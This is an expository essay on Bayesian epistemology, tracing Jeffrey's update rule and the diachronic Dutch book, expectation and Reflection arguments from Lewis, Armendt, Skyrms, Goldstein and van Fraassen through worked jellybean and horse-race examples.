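# Diachronic Dutch books, the reflection principle and the case for Richard Jeffrey's update rule

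## Jeffrey's rule and the first betting argument about changing one's mind, 1957 to 1973

Bayesian epistemology is the branch of philosophy that treats belief as a matter of degree and uses the probability calculus to work out which degrees of belief fit together. Its oldest results concern a person's opinions at a single moment, not how those opinions should change when the person sees or hears something new. The standard rule for changing them goes back to Thomas Bayes in the eighteenth century and applies when experience makes some proposition certain. The American philosopher Richard Jeffrey (1926–2002) thought this seldom happens and proposed a more general rule. Much of the later debate is about whether someone who plans to depart from these rules thereby agrees to a series of bets that together guarantee a loss.

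### Credence as a price

A credence is a person's degree of belief in a proposition, on a scale from 0 to 1. It can be interpreted as a price. In *Subjective Probability*, Jeffrey (2004) imagines a ticket worth $10 if there was once life on Mars and nothing if there was not. Someone who thinks $1 is exactly the right price for it has credence 0.1 in life on Mars. If the ticket pays 1 unit, its fair price equals the credence. This idealisation assumes that every unit of money matters equally to the bettor and that she will buy or sell at her fair price.

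A Dutch book is a set of bets, each fair by a person's own credences, that together lose her money whatever happens. Suppose a bettor has credence 0.5 that a jellybean in a closed bag is red, 0.3 that it is green, and 0.7 that it is one or the other. A bookmaker sells her a ticket on red and a ticket on green for 0.8 in all, and buys from her a ticket on red-or-green for 0.7, where each ticket pays 1 if it wins. Whatever the colour, her two tickets pay exactly what she owes on the third, so she loses 0.1.

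Few people meet such a bookmaker, but the argument does not depend on meeting one. Frank Ramsey, the Cambridge philosopher who described such bets in the 1920s, saw a more fundamental problem. In *Coherence*, Skyrms interprets Ramsey's cunning bettor as a dramatic device for exposing an inconsistency in which the person has given the same arrangement two different values because it was described in two ways.

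The examples below use the same jellybean. Let R be "it is red" and C "it is cinnamon". Before anyone looks, the bettor's credence in R is 0.5. Her credence in C given R, written P(C|R), is 0.9, since most red beans in this bag are cinnamon, and P(C|not R) is 0.2. Her credence in C is therefore 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.55.

Now somebody takes the bean out in full daylight. Under the standard rule, the bettor's credence in C becomes 0.9 if she becomes certain that the bean is red, and 0.2 if she becomes certain that it is not. This rule is called conditioning (or conditionalization). When she becomes certain of E, and of nothing stronger, her new credence in A should equal her old credence in A given E.

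### Learning by candlelight

Conditioning needs a proposition that becomes certain, and some philosophers thought that probability itself requires one. C. I. Lewis, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Clarence Irving Lewis* describes as perhaps the most important American academic philosopher of the 1930s and 1940s, held that nothing can be probable unless something is certain. The argument is that if the evidence for a claim is itself only probable, it must be probable on some further evidence, and so on, until the chain ends in something the person cannot doubt. Lewis thought it ends in immediate experience, because a person can doubt that a bean is red but not that it now looks reddish.

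Jeffrey came to the subject from logical positivism, through an MA with Rudolf Carnap and a PhD with Carl Hempel, according to Jeffrey's *Curriculum Vitae*. The doctoral thesis, *Contributions to the Theory of Inductive Probability* (1957), contained the beginnings of the new rule, and *The Logic of Decision* gave it its usual form in 1965. Jeffrey's example there was a piece of cloth seen by candlelight. The look changes how confident the observer is about the colour, but makes no colour certain. There may also be no other proposition, among those the observer could have had an opinion about beforehand, that sums up exactly what the look conveyed. "It looks reddish" is too coarse, because many different looks would fit it and they ought not all to have the same effect. The observer has learned something, but if no proposition captures the experience, there is nothing to condition on.

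Jeffrey's way out was to let the experience act directly on credences over a partition, which is a set of propositions of which exactly one is true. Each member is a cell. For the bean the partition has two cells, R and not R. Jeffrey's rule then carries the change through to everything else:

new P(A) = the sum, over the cells E, of old P(A|E) × new P(E).

Suppose a look by candlelight raises the credence in R from 0.5 to 0.8. The new credence in C is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76. If the look had instead lowered the credence in R to 0.2, the credence in C would have been 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.34. If it had raised the credence in R to 1, the credence in C would have been 0.9, as in ordinary conditioning, which is a special case of Jeffrey's rule.

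The rule is equivalent to a condition called rigidity (some writers call it invariance), on which credences conditional on each cell stay the same through the change. By the probability calculus alone, the new credence in A is the sum over cells of new P(A|E) × new P(E). If the conditional credences have not changed, substituting the old ones gives Jeffrey's rule. Conversely, when the rule is applied to "A and E" for one particular cell E, every other cell contributes zero, so new P(A and E) = old P(A|E) × new P(E). Dividing by new P(E), provided it is not zero, gives new P(A|E) = old P(A|E). In the bean example, the look that changes the cell's credence to 0.8 makes the credence in "red and cinnamon" 0.72, and 0.72 / 0.8 is still 0.9.

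Using the rule here therefore depends on the assumption that the look bears on flavour only through colour. If the candle also revealed a glossy coating that the bettor associates with cinnamon, P(C|R) itself should rise, and applying the rule to R and not R would give the wrong answer. Jeffrey accepted this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* notes that he did not treat rigidity as a strict requirement on rational change of belief. This leaves open when one may reasonably assume rigidity.

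That tolerance belongs to a wider outlook, which Jeffrey later named radical probabilism. On this view, learning need not make anything certain or follow any single update rule, and there is no ideal, unbiased set of opinions from which all inquiry ought to start. In *Probable knowledge*, first published in 1968, Jeffrey argued that belief should take over the role philosophers had given to knowledge. Bogen (2017), in *Notes to Theory and Observation in Science*, credits Jeffrey with doing what C. I. Lewis thought impossible, since uncertain evidence can now support a high credence in something else. That seems right as far as the arithmetic goes, but Lewis also wanted to know what entitles anyone to the evidence. The rule doesn't answer that, because it takes the 0.8 as an input.

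### De Finetti's conditional bet and Hacking's objection

Is there a betting argument for either rule, like the one for the laws of probability? The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti had given part of such an argument in 1937, dealing with conditional credences.

A conditional bet is a bet that lapses, with the price refunded, if its condition turns out false. A ticket on C conditional on R pays 1 if the bean is red and cinnamon and nothing if it is red and some other flavour. If the bean is not red, the holder gets her money back. De Finetti took P(C|R) to be the fair price of this ticket. Call that price x. Two ordinary tickets have the same effect between them: one that pays 1 if the bean is red and cinnamon, and one that pays x if it is not red. Since the pair and the single ticket pay the same in every case, they should cost the same:

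x = P(C and R) + x × P(not R).

Rearranging gives x = P(C and R) / P(R), which for the bean is 0.45 / 0.5 = 0.9. If the bettor priced the conditional ticket at 0.8 and kept her other credences, the bookmaker would buy it from her for 0.8 and sell her the equivalent pair for 0.45 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.85. The payoffs would cancel, so she would lose 0.05.

Many textbooks treat the ratio as the definition of conditional probability. Jeffrey objected that people often make conditional judgements without having the credences that would go into the ratio. For example, someone can be sure that a coin would have an even chance of heads if tossed without having any particular credence that it will be tossed. On this account, the ratio links conditional judgements to unconditional ones, each with its own betting price, and de Finetti's argument has to prove that link because it isn't true by definition.

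De Finetti's argument applies only to credences held at a single time, as Ian Hacking pointed out in 1967. The 0.9 is what the bettor will pay today for a ticket on C that lapses if the bean is not red. Tomorrow, having learned that the bean is red, she will put a price on a plain ticket on C, and the argument does not require the second price to match the first. She could price C at 0.7, adjust her other credences to suit, and be coherent on both days. Hacking called the assumption that the prices match the dynamic assumption of personalism, the view that probabilities are personal degrees of belief, and held that no coherence argument could establish it. Henry Kyburg, another critic, later made the same complaint. Skyrms reports Kyburg's view that anyone who valued the theory for what it showed about scientific inference would value it for its account of how evidence changes opinion, yet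 the theory gave no reason to change one's opinions in that way. Ramsey and de Finetti had both endorsed conditioning, but Skyrms finds no explicit coherence argument for it in either of them.

### Lewis's argument

The missing argument came from David Lewis, a philosopher at Princeton (not C. I. Lewis). In a 1997 introduction to *Why conditionalize?*, Lewis recalled writing the paper in 1972 as a course handout, believing the argument was already well known. Paul Teller first published the argument in *Conditionalization and observation* (1973), where he thanked Lewis for it and described it as entirely Lewis's own.

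Lewis considered the bettor's plan for changing her mind. Suppose that tomorrow someone will tell her truthfully whether the bean is red, and she has already decided to price C at 0.7 if she learns R. If she conditioned, she would price it at 0.9. She and the bookmaker both know her plan, and the bookmaker knows nothing that she doesn't.

1. Today he sells her the ticket on C conditional on R, at her fair price of 0.9.
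2. Today he also sells her a small side bet, a ticket that pays 0.2 if the bean is red. Her credence in R is 0.5, so its fair price is 0.1.
3. Tomorrow, if she learns R, he buys from her a plain ticket on C, at her new fair price of 0.7. If she learns that the bean is not red, he does nothing.

Her gains and losses are these:

| Bet | Red and cinnamon | Red, not cinnamon | Not red |
|---|---|---|---|
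| Conditional ticket, bought at 0.9 | +0.1 | −0.9 | 0 |
| Side bet, bought at 0.1 | +0.1 | +0.1 | −0.1 |
| Plain ticket on C, sold at 0.7 | −0.3 | +0.7 | no bet |
| Total | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

In the first and third bets, if the bean is red, she has bought a ticket at 0.9 and sold its equivalent at 0.7, so she loses 0.2 whatever the flavour. If the bean is not red, those two bets cost her nothing. Together they give her a risk of loss with no chance of gain, but the loss is not yet certain. The side bet makes it certain, because it gains her 0.1 when the bean is red and costs her 0.1 when it is not, leaving her 0.1 worse off either way. In general, when the planned credence in A on learning E is lower than P(A|E), the sure loss equals the difference between them multiplied by P(E). When the planned credence is higher, the bookmaker buys the conditional ticket from her today and sells her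 the plain ticket if she learns E. She still buys the side bet, which again pays the size of the difference if E is true, and the sure loss is the same. Howson's *Dutch book arguments and consistency* uses this three-bet form; other presentations split the conditional ticket into its two ordinary parts and so count four bets.

A Dutch strategy is a bookmaker's plan to offer bets at different times, each fair when he offers it, that together guarantee the bettor a loss. He must do this without using any knowledge she lacks.

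Skyrms locates the fault in the bettor's plan, much as Ramsey located it in clashing prices. The bettor has two ways to bet on cinnamon on condition that the bean is red. She can buy the conditional ticket now, or she can set money aside and buy a plain ticket tomorrow if she learns R. Both methods pay off in the same cases, but her plan commits her to a price of 0.9 by the first and 0.7 by the second. The parallel with the single-time case is close but imperfect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that she will have the 0.7 price only later and does not hold both prices at once, so the conflict looks less like plain inconsistency than the clash over red and green did. However, she already holds the plan today, along with the 0.9 price.

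This kind of argument would show little if the bookmaker could do the same to someone who conditions. Skyrms proved in 1987 that he cannot. If the bettor plans to condition, her credences after learning R will be the ones she now has on the supposition that R. So on that supposition she already values at zero any bet she will consider fair tomorrow if she learns R. The same holds for bets offered if she learns that the bean is not red. She also values today's bets at zero. The whole strategy therefore has an expected value of zero by her present credences, whereas one that lost in every case would have a negative expected value. Rescorla states the setting exactly in *A Dutch Book Theorem and Converse Dutch Book Theorem for Kolmogorov Conditionalization*. The person will learn which member of a finite partition is true, and gives each member a positive credence beforehand. In that setting,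 conditioning is the only update rule that avoids a Dutch strategy.

Rescorla also separates the mathematical theorem from the argument people build on it. To conclude that one ought to condition, one must add that planning for a sure loss is irrational, and many philosophers doubt that a defect in someone's betting is a defect in their beliefs.

The argument must target a plan, because one can look back and find a losing pair of bets in the history of almost anyone who has changed their mind. Gallow's *Diachronic Dutch Books & Evidential Import* gives the example of someone with credence 0.6 in a proposition who buys a ticket on it for 0.6. Evidence then lowers the credence to 0.4, and the person buys a ticket against the proposition, also for 0.6. The two tickets cost 1.2 and will pay 1 between them. This doesn't show that credences must never fall from 0.6 to 0.4. The bookmaker could not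 have arranged the loss beforehand, because the evidence might have gone the other way, and the person would then not have bought the second ticket at that price. To guarantee a loss, he needs to know today what price the person will accept tomorrow in each case that might arise.

Bas van Fraassen, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, pointed out that the bookmaker has no such strategy against someone who has made no commitment in advance. Someone who decides what to think about C only after learning R may end up at 0.7 without ever having been open to a sure loss. Gallow remarks that the same may be true of someone who picks new credences at random. Lewis's argument therefore counts against a settled plan to do something other than condition, but it does not show that everyone must have a plan.

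The betting argument also does not cover the candlelight example. The bookmaker's last move is a plain bet on C, which cancels the conditional ticket only if the bettor has by then learned that the bean is red, and a look by candlelight does not tell her that. Suppose that if the look raises her probability for R to 0.8, she plans to move her probability for C to 0.6, where Jeffrey's rule requires 0.76. The bookmaker can sell her the conditional ticket today at 0.9 and buy a plain ticket on C from her after the look at 0.6. But if the bean turns out to be green and lime-flavoured, she gets her 0.9 back, owes nothing on the plain ticket, and keeps the 0.6. To exploit a departure from Jeffrey's rule, the bookmaker would need different bets, which Brad Armendt devised in 1980 and Skyrms, in another form, in 1987.

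## Betting arguments for Jeffrey's rule: Armendt in 1980 and Skyrms in 1987

Jeffrey's rule is equivalent to rigidity, so a coherent bettor can depart from it only by changing some conditional credence. If she plans to put C at 0.6 once the look has raised R to 0.8, she could keep P(C|not R) at 0.2 and lower P(C|R) from 0.9 to 0.7, since 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.6. The bookmaker could not exploit this plan with a plain ticket on C, but he can by trading conditional tickets both before and after the look.

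### A price that falls whatever the look

Armendt's *Is There a Dutch Book Argument for Probability Kinematics?* (1980) begins with a plan under which P(C|R) falls no matter how the look affects the credence in R. Suppose P(C|R) always falls to 0.7.

1. Before the look, the bookmaker sells the bettor a ticket on C conditional on R, at 0.9.
2. He also sells her a side bet that pays 0.1 if the bean is red. Her credence in R is 0.5, so she pays 0.05.
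3. After the look, he buys from her a new ticket on C conditional on R, at 0.7, which she now thinks fair.

If the bean is red, the payouts on the two tickets cancel, and the bookmaker keeps the 0.2 difference between their prices. He also keeps the 0.05 from the side bet and pays out 0.1 on it, so he gains 0.15. If the bean is not red, each side refunds the other's ticket and he keeps the 0.05. Lewis's side bet was twice as large, which made the bettor's loss the same in both cases. With Armendt's, the loss differs between the two cases, but the bettor loses in both.

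The argument doesn't require her to become certain of the colour. Someone must eventually learn it to settle the bets, but the last trade takes place by candlelight, while she is still uncertain. The argument also assumes nothing about what the look conveys. She will lower her price whatever she sees, so nothing she sees can be her reason for lowering it.

### A price that depends on the look

Now suppose there are two possible looks, which she considers equally likely. One would raise her credence in R to 0.8, and the other would lower it to 0.2. She plans to lower P(C|R) to 0.7 after the first look and raise it to 0.95 after the second.

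The earlier bets no longer guarantee the bookmaker a profit. If he sells the conditional ticket at 0.9 and the second look occurs, he must either buy a matching ticket at 0.95, and lose 0.05 if the bean is red, or keep an open bet on its flavour. If he buys at 0.9 instead, he faces the same kind of choice after the first look. He needs an opening bet that lapses unless the look he can exploit occurs.

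Armendt therefore makes the first ticket conditional on two things, that the bean is red and that her new credence in R is 0.8. Its fair price is her present credence in C given both. After the look she will accept 0.7 for a ticket conditional on R alone, so the bookmaker can count on a profit of 0.2 only if today's price is still 0.9:

P(C | R and my new credence in R is 0.8) = P(C | R).

Under the independence condition, information about her new credences makes no difference to her credence in C, given the true cell. If the condition failed, and today's price for a bet on C conditional on both the cell and her new credences were already 0.7, the bookmaker would be buying and selling at the same price.

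Let her present credence that the bean is red and that the look will take R to 0.8 be 0.4. A side bet paying 0.1 in that case then costs her 0.04. Her gains and losses are:

| Bets | Credence rises to 0.8, bean red | Credence rises to 0.8, bean not red | Credence falls to 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket on C bought at 0.9, matching ticket sold at 0.7 | −0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Side bet, bought at 0.04 | +0.06 | −0.04 | −0.04 |
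| Total | −0.14 | −0.04 | −0.04 |

The general argument replaces "0.8" with the set of all new credences in R for which her planned P(C|R) falls below 0.9. If the planned value varies within the set, the bookmaker relies on the smallest drop. If the drops shrink towards zero, he picks a smaller set in which they don't. If the plan makes P(C|R) depend on the new credences in all the cells together, the first ticket must mention them all. Armendt also considers the possibility that some factor other than the new credences affects the planned value. The argument extends to that factor if a matching independence condition holds for it, and otherwise gives no Dutch book.

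Armendt illustrates the condition with a coin that someone tosses ten times. Suppose a person is told that the coin is fair, and also that after the ninth toss her credence that it is fair will be between 0.2 and 0.3. Her credence in heads on the tenth toss should still be 1/2, because the earlier tosses will mislead her about the coin but don't affect how it lands next.

The condition fails for propositions about the person's own beliefs, such as "my new credence in R will be between 0.5 and 0.6". It also fails for anything in the world that varies with those beliefs once the cell is given. Suppose some beans have a glossy coating, gloss makes the bettor more confident of red, and glossy red beans are cinnamon more often than other red beans. Then news that she will become confident of red is evidence of cinnamon even given that the bean is red. Armendt therefore concludes that a plan leads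 to a Dutch book if it violates Jeffrey's rule for propositions that meet the condition, but need not if it violates the rule only for other propositions.

Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, shows that the independence condition is equivalent to rigidity for someone who trusts her coming change of opinion, meaning that her present credences, on the supposition that she will later hold certain credences, equal those later credences. (This is a version of van Fraassen's Reflection.) Her later P(C|R) is then her present credence in C given both R and the fact that she will hold those later credences. The independence condition and rigidity both say that this equals her present P(C|R). Armendt's argument therefore shows that someone who already thinks a look by candlelight will bear on flavour only through colour must plan to act on that opinion. It does not show that the look ought to leave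 P(C|R) unchanged.

### Daylight as a third moment

Skyrms's 1987 argument adds a later observation. In *Coherence*, Skyrms has the bettor set her prices three times: before looking, after a look in dim light, and again when the lights go up and she becomes certain of the colour. Lewis's argument then applies twice.

After looking at the bean by candlelight, she has some set of credences and is about to learn in daylight whether it is red. This is Lewis's setting, with the candlelit credences as the starting point. If the bean proves to be red, her daylight credence in C must equal her candlelit P(C|R).

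The second application covers the whole period from before the look to daylight. She will also learn whether the bean is red over this period, so if it is, her daylight credence in C must equal her original P(C|R), which is 0.9. The candlelit P(C|R) equals the same daylight credence, so it equals the original P(C|R). The same reasoning applies to not R, and the two results together are rigidity.

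Suppose instead that her candlelit P(C|R) is 0.7. If she would price C at 0.9 after learning in daylight that the bean is red, the bookmaker buys a conditional ticket from her by candlelight at 0.7 and sells her a plain ticket in daylight at 0.9. If her daylight price would be 0.7, he sells her the conditional ticket at 0.9 before the candlelit look and buys a plain ticket from her in daylight at 0.7. No daylight price protects her against both strategies.

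Skyrms also proved a converse for this setting. A bettor is safe if she always updates by Jeffrey's rule and allows that the look might leave her with any distribution of credence over the colours that gives each colour positive credence. The second condition is needed because she could follow the rule and still expect every possible look to raise her credence in R.

The second application uses the assumption about what the look conveys. It requires "the bean is red" to be everything relevant that she has learned between the first moment and the last, even though she has also looked at the bean by candlelight. Skyrms therefore requires her daylight credences to depend only on her original credences and the announced colour, and not on how the candlelight affected her.

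The proof fails without that requirement, as the glossy coating shows. Suppose that by candlelight she can see clearly whether the bean is glossy but remains uncertain of its colour. Half the red beans are glossy, and she gives cinnamon 0.98 for a glossy red bean and 0.82 for a matt one, which averages to the original 0.9. Her candlelit P(C|R) will be 0.98 or 0.82, so rigidity fails either way. In daylight, if the bean is red, she will price C at the same figure. The bookmaker who sold her the conditional ticket at 0.9 can then buy it back at a gain of 0.08 if the bean is matt, but would lose 0.08 if it is glossy. No set of bets guarantees him a profit, because she is conditioning on colour and gloss together, and by Skyrms's earlier theorem people who condition are not open to a Dutch book.

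### What each argument costs

Armendt's argument requires the bettor to have credences about her own future credences, and Armendt grants that some readers will object to these. Jeffrey had a different reason to be wary of them. If the bettor can become certain that her credence in R is now 0.8, she has learned a proposition, and Jeffrey's rule becomes ordinary conditioning on a proposition about her own mind. Skyrms remarks that such conditioning solves a slightly different problem from the one Jeffrey posed, in which no proposition becomes certain.

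The three-stage argument uses only credences about colour and flavour, but unlike Armendt's, it does not by itself guarantee a loss from the outset. Suppose the bettor would violate rigidity only after a look that raised her credence in R to 0.8. The bookmaker must wait for that look. If it comes, and she then prices the conditional ticket at 0.7 and would price C at 0.9 in daylight, he can guarantee that she loses 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. If the other look comes, she loses nothing. To guarantee a loss from the outset, he needs one more bet today, on which look will occur. Skyrms therefore obtains an unconditional Dutch book only when the bettor gives some positive credence to her violating the rule, so this version again requires credences about credences.

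The other drawback is that the argument relies on a later moment of certainty. Someone who will eat the bean in the dark never sets a daylight price, so the bookmaker's last trade never happens. Gallow, in *Diachronic Dutch Books & Evidential Import*, points out that applying a result about the three-stage setting to someone who gets only the candlelit look requires the premise that an ideally rational person would not follow, in the first stage alone, a plan that would be exploitable if the second stage came too.

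This matters less for someone who merely doubts that the lights will go up. If she gives daylight some chance, and thinks its arrival has nothing to do with colour or flavour, the bookmaker can make every ticket conditional on daylight and sell her a side bet on whether it comes. The difficulty remains for someone who is certain that it will not come. It would be odd for her opinion about the flavour of red beans to depend on whether somebody will later turn on a lamp. This seems a good reason to accept Gallow's extra premise, but it is a reason about evidence and does not follow from the threat of losing money. Armendt's argument avoids the difficulty because its final trade comes immediately after the look.

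### When conditional credences should change

Weisberg, a critic of Jeffrey's rule, also uses a jellybean example. A person looks at the bean and becomes fairly confident that it is red, then discovers that the lighting is tinted red. Philosophers call this discovery an undercutting defeater, because it should undercut the support that the look gave.

Let T be "the light is tinted". Before the look, her credence in T is 0.1, whether or not the bean is red (R). The look raises her credence in R to 0.8. If she then learns T, her credence in R should fall back to about 0.5. This requires that, after the look, she think a tinted light four times as probable if the bean is not red as if it is, to offset her credences of 0.8 in R and 0.2 in not R. But rigidity keeps P(T|R) and P(T|not R) at 0.1 each, so T stays irrelevant to R, and learning T leaves her credence in R at 0.8.

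Konek proves in *The Art of Learning* that a rigid change never makes a proposition relevant to a cell if it was irrelevant before. In Konek's example, a person's left arm starts to tingle and she becomes much more confident that she is about to have a heart attack. Before the tingling, the fact that she had been leaning on her elbow for an hour was irrelevant to whether she would have one. Afterwards, it should make her less confident of a heart attack, but rigidity prevents this. Since almost any experience might come from a faulty process, Konek concludes that rigidity almost never holds.

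These cases do not refute the betting arguments. Given that the bean is not red, a jump in her credence in R makes a tinted light more likely, so the independence condition fails for T and Armendt's argument never applied to T. It is harder to say how widely the rule still applies. *Jeffrey conditioning, rigidity, and the defeasible red jelly bean* (2014) defends the modest view that one can apply the rule to a particular proposition without assuming rigidity for every proposition. On that view, the rule can still be right for flavour, since the lamp makes no difference to the bean's flavour once its colour is given.

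In *Is conditioning really incompatible with holism?*, Wagner (2011) answers that Weisberg applied the rule to the wrong partition, and that one combining colour with lighting would work. Suppose that after looking, her credences are 0.675 for a red bean in plain light, 0.075 for a bean of another colour in plain light, and 0.125 for each kind of bean in tinted light. Her credence that the bean is red (R) is then 0.8, and learning that the light is tinted (T) lowers it to 0.5.

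This repairs the example, but the look must now supply three independent numbers instead of one. Carried far enough, the repair makes the rule trivial. Skyrms (2006) notes in *Diachronic Coherence and Radical Probabilism* that with finitely many possibilities, every change of credence follows Jeffrey's rule on the finest partition. Armendt had earlier noted that the rule is useless if the partition includes everything, and that each enlargement of the partition makes the independence condition more demanding.

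Christensen objects that Jeffrey's rule takes the new credences produced by a look as given, even though how far the look should move someone depends on her background beliefs about lamps and eyesight. According to Konek, Jeffrey was content with this and thought that people learn to turn experience into sensible credences through training, in a laboratory for example. Miller makes a similar division in reply to Weisberg, arguing that conditioning is only one part of a Bayesian account of perception and that the part that fixes the input need not keep independent propositions independent. Konek would rather replace Jeffrey's rule with one that makes the effect of background beliefs explicit, and Gallow proposes another replacement in *How to Learn from Theory-Dependent Evidence*.

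Skyrms concedes in the 2006 paper that there is no coherence argument for Jeffrey's rule unless the partition captures what the person learned, and adds that the same is true of conditioning. Without a guarantee that she learned only that the bean is red, there is no argument for conditioning on "the bean is red" either. If she also glimpsed a glossy coating in full daylight, 0.9 would be the wrong credence in cinnamon.

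*Fine-Grained Evidence* (Yablo 2026) challenges rigidity even where something becomes certain. Al, Betty and Cleo each toss a fair coin, and someone has bet on three heads. She learns that Al's coin or Betty's landed heads. Conditioning on this raises her credence in three heads from 1/8 to 1/6, which is right if she merely read it on a sign. But if she saw one of the two coins land heads and couldn't tell whose it was, while a curtain hid the other, the hidden coin is as likely to be heads as tails. Her credence that both landed heads should then be 1/2, and her credence in three heads 1/4. Yablo proposes a rule, active conditioning, under which an experience can make the evidence certain and also change the credences of the different ways the evidence might be true.

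The usual reply is that she learned more than "Al's coin or Betty's landed heads". She also learned that the coin she was watching landed heads, and conditioning on that gives 1/4 as well. Yablo accepts that the case can be described this way but doubts that people can always consult such details about how they learned something, which is close to what Jeffrey thought about candlelight. The dispute doesn't help the bookmaker. In Lewis's setting, she would learn only whether "Al's coin or Betty's landed heads" is true, but here the hidden coin may still be heads if the watched one lands tails. The bookmaker can sell her a ticket on three heads conditional on that proposition, but he has no guarantee that the ticket will lapse if the watched coin lands tails.

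## Present credence as expected future credence: Goldstein, van Fraassen and Skyrms, 1983 to 2006

In 1983 the statistician Michael Goldstein published a constraint that, unlike all the arguments so far, doesn't need a partition that captures what the person learned. His paper *The Prevision of a Prevision* concerns what a person should now expect her later expectations to be ("prevision" is de Finetti's word for expectation). For credences, this gives the expectation principle, that a person's present credence in a proposition should equal the expected value of her later credence in it. If the bettor thinks a look by candlelight is equally likely to raise her credence in red to 0.8 or lower it to 0.2, her credence in red should now be 0.5. Jeffrey's rule would take her credence in cinnamon to 0.76 or 0.34, so that credence should now be 0.55.

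### Preferences known in advance

In *Temporal coherence*, Goldstein later derived the result from a principle about preferences. He argues that a person's preferences today cannot determine her preferences tomorrow, because she may come across unexpected information or think of something new. That reason does not apply when she already knows what she will prefer tomorrow. According to the temporal sure preference principle, if she knows now that she will not strictly prefer B to A at some later time, she should not strictly prefer B to A now. A and B are small penalties, which Goldstein would ideally have people pay in tickets for a lottery with a single prize, so that a change of preference reflects a change in credence and not in how much she values money.

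The bettor can know some of her future preferences today, because they hold whatever she learns. Suppose that tomorrow she will name a number and incur a penalty equal to the square of its distance from 1 if the bean is cinnamon, or from 0 if it is not. She knows today, without knowing what her credence q in cinnamon will be then, that naming q will give her the lowest expected penalty and that naming q + 0.1 will raise it by 0.01.

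Now suppose she violates the expectation principle. Her credence in cinnamon is 0.55, but she expects tomorrow's credence, q, to average 0.45. By her present credences, q will be 0.1 too low on average, so naming q + 0.1 would reduce the expected penalty by 0.01. She therefore prefers q + 0.1 today, although she knows she will reject it tomorrow. A gap of any size produces the same conflict. Troffaes and Goldstein give the general form of the argument in *A Note on the Temporal Sure Preference Principle* (2013). Judged by a person's present expectations, her later expectation of a quantity must have an expected squared error no greater than that of any other estimate she could make by then.

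Conditioning has a more modest role here than in Lewis's argument. Goldstein, in *Subjective Bayesian Analysis*, denies that anyone has proved that beliefs should change by conditioning. Betting arguments eliminate rival rules only among rules whose sole inputs are present credences and the observed data, whereas a real investigator may also read more or analyse the problem further before the data arrive. What follows from temporal sure preference is a looser connection:

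later credence in A = present credence in A given what she observes + a remainder,

where the remainder has an expected value of zero whatever she observes. Suppose the bettor sees in daylight that the bean is red and also notices whether it is glossy. Conditioning on colour alone gives cinnamon 0.9, and the coating adds a remainder of +0.08 or −0.08, with equal chances. Goldstein compares conditioning to a climate model, which can provide a useful average forecast without being the climate.

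Goldstein says that temporal sure preference is not a requirement of rationality. Doctor Jekyll may think, without contradiction, that the judgements he will make as Mister Hyde are worse than his present ones. Troffaes and Goldstein add the more ordinary case of someone who expects to forget things. They recommend deciding for each problem whether the principle is reasonable.

Yudkowsky's essay *Conservation of Expected Evidence* gave the expectation principle another name. The essay cites Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches and complained in 1631 that accusers treated both a wicked life and a virtuous one as proof of guilt. If one of these raises the probability of guilt, the other must lower it. A believer also cannot expect a test to strengthen her belief on average. If her credence is 0.9 and she gives a test a 90% chance of raising it to 0.95, she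 must expect the other result to lower it to 0.45.

Yudkowsky's derivation is narrower than Goldstein's. It starts from the identity P(H) = P(H|E) × P(E) + P(H|not E) × P(not E), in which every term is a present credence. To conclude anything about future credences, one has to assume that the person will condition on E or on not E.

### Reflection and the horse race

Van Fraassen proposed a stronger principle in *Belief and the Will* (1984). According to Reflection, a person's credence in A, on the supposition that her later credence in A will be r, should be r:

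P(A | my later credence in A will be r) = r.

Reflection implies the expectation principle when r has finitely many possible values. Her present credence in A is the sum, over those values, of P(A | her later credence in A will be r) × P(her later credence in A will be r). Reflection replaces the first factor with r, so the sum is the expected value of her later credence in A.

The reverse does not hold for a single proposition. Suppose the bettor thinks her credence in red is equally likely to become 0.8 or 0.2. She now gives red a credence of 0.6 on the supposition that her credence will become 0.8, and 0.4 on the supposition that it will become 0.2. Her present credence and the average of her possible later credences are both 0.5, yet she violates Reflection.

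Van Fraassen's betting argument uses a horse race. Let H be "this horse will win" and E be "tomorrow my credence in H will be 1/3". The bettor's present credences are P(E) = 0.4 and P(not H and E) = 0.3, so P(not H|E) is 0.75. If E is true, however, her credence in not H tomorrow will be 2/3. Today the bookmaker sells her three bets at her own prices:

1. A ticket that pays 1 if E is true and the horse loses, for 0.3.
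2. A ticket that pays 0.75 if E is false, for 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.45.
3. A ticket that pays 1/12, the difference between 0.75 and 2/3, if E is true, for about 0.033.

She has paid about 0.783. If E turns out false tomorrow, the second ticket pays 0.75 and the others are worthless. If E turns out true, the third ticket pays 1/12, and the first is now a plain bet against the horse, which the bookmaker buys back at her new price of 2/3. She receives 0.75 in either case, so she has lost about 0.033 before the race starts.

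The bets have the same structure as Lewis's, and the loss is again the difference between the two prices multiplied by P(E). Lewis's bookmaker needed her to have a plan for updating, but here the condition of the bets itself specifies tomorrow's price. The strategy therefore works whether she reaches 1/3 by conditioning, by Jeffrey's rule or on a whim. The bookmaker needs to know only her present credences about the horse and about her own later opinion.

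This generality makes the argument powerful but the conclusion harder to accept, because the same bets work against someone who expects to reach a credence of 1/3 through a drug or a bad memory. Goldstein would not apply temporal sure preference to such a person. Van Fraassen defended Reflection as a general requirement because he likened stating a credence to making a commitment.

### Skyrms's geometry

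In 2006 Skyrms approached these principles through the theory of arbitrage, or trading at a guaranteed profit. Suppose that today apples cost $1 and oranges $3, and that tomorrow oranges will cost $1 and apples either $1 or $2. A trader can sell an orange today for delivery tomorrow, buy two apples with the proceeds and keep the remaining dollar. Tomorrow, at worst, he will exchange one apple for the orange he owes and still have the other.

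The trade involves no probabilities. It works because an orange costs three times as much as an apple today and can cost no more than an apple tomorrow. With any finite number of goods, arbitrage is impossible exactly when today's list of prices is a weighted sum of tomorrow's possible lists, with no negative weights.

The goods can also be tickets that pay 1 if some proposition is true, with a person's credences as the prices. A ticket on something certain costs 1 on both days, so the weights must add up to 1. Her credences today must therefore be a weighted average of the credences she might have tomorrow. If they are not, some combination of tickets guarantees her a loss.

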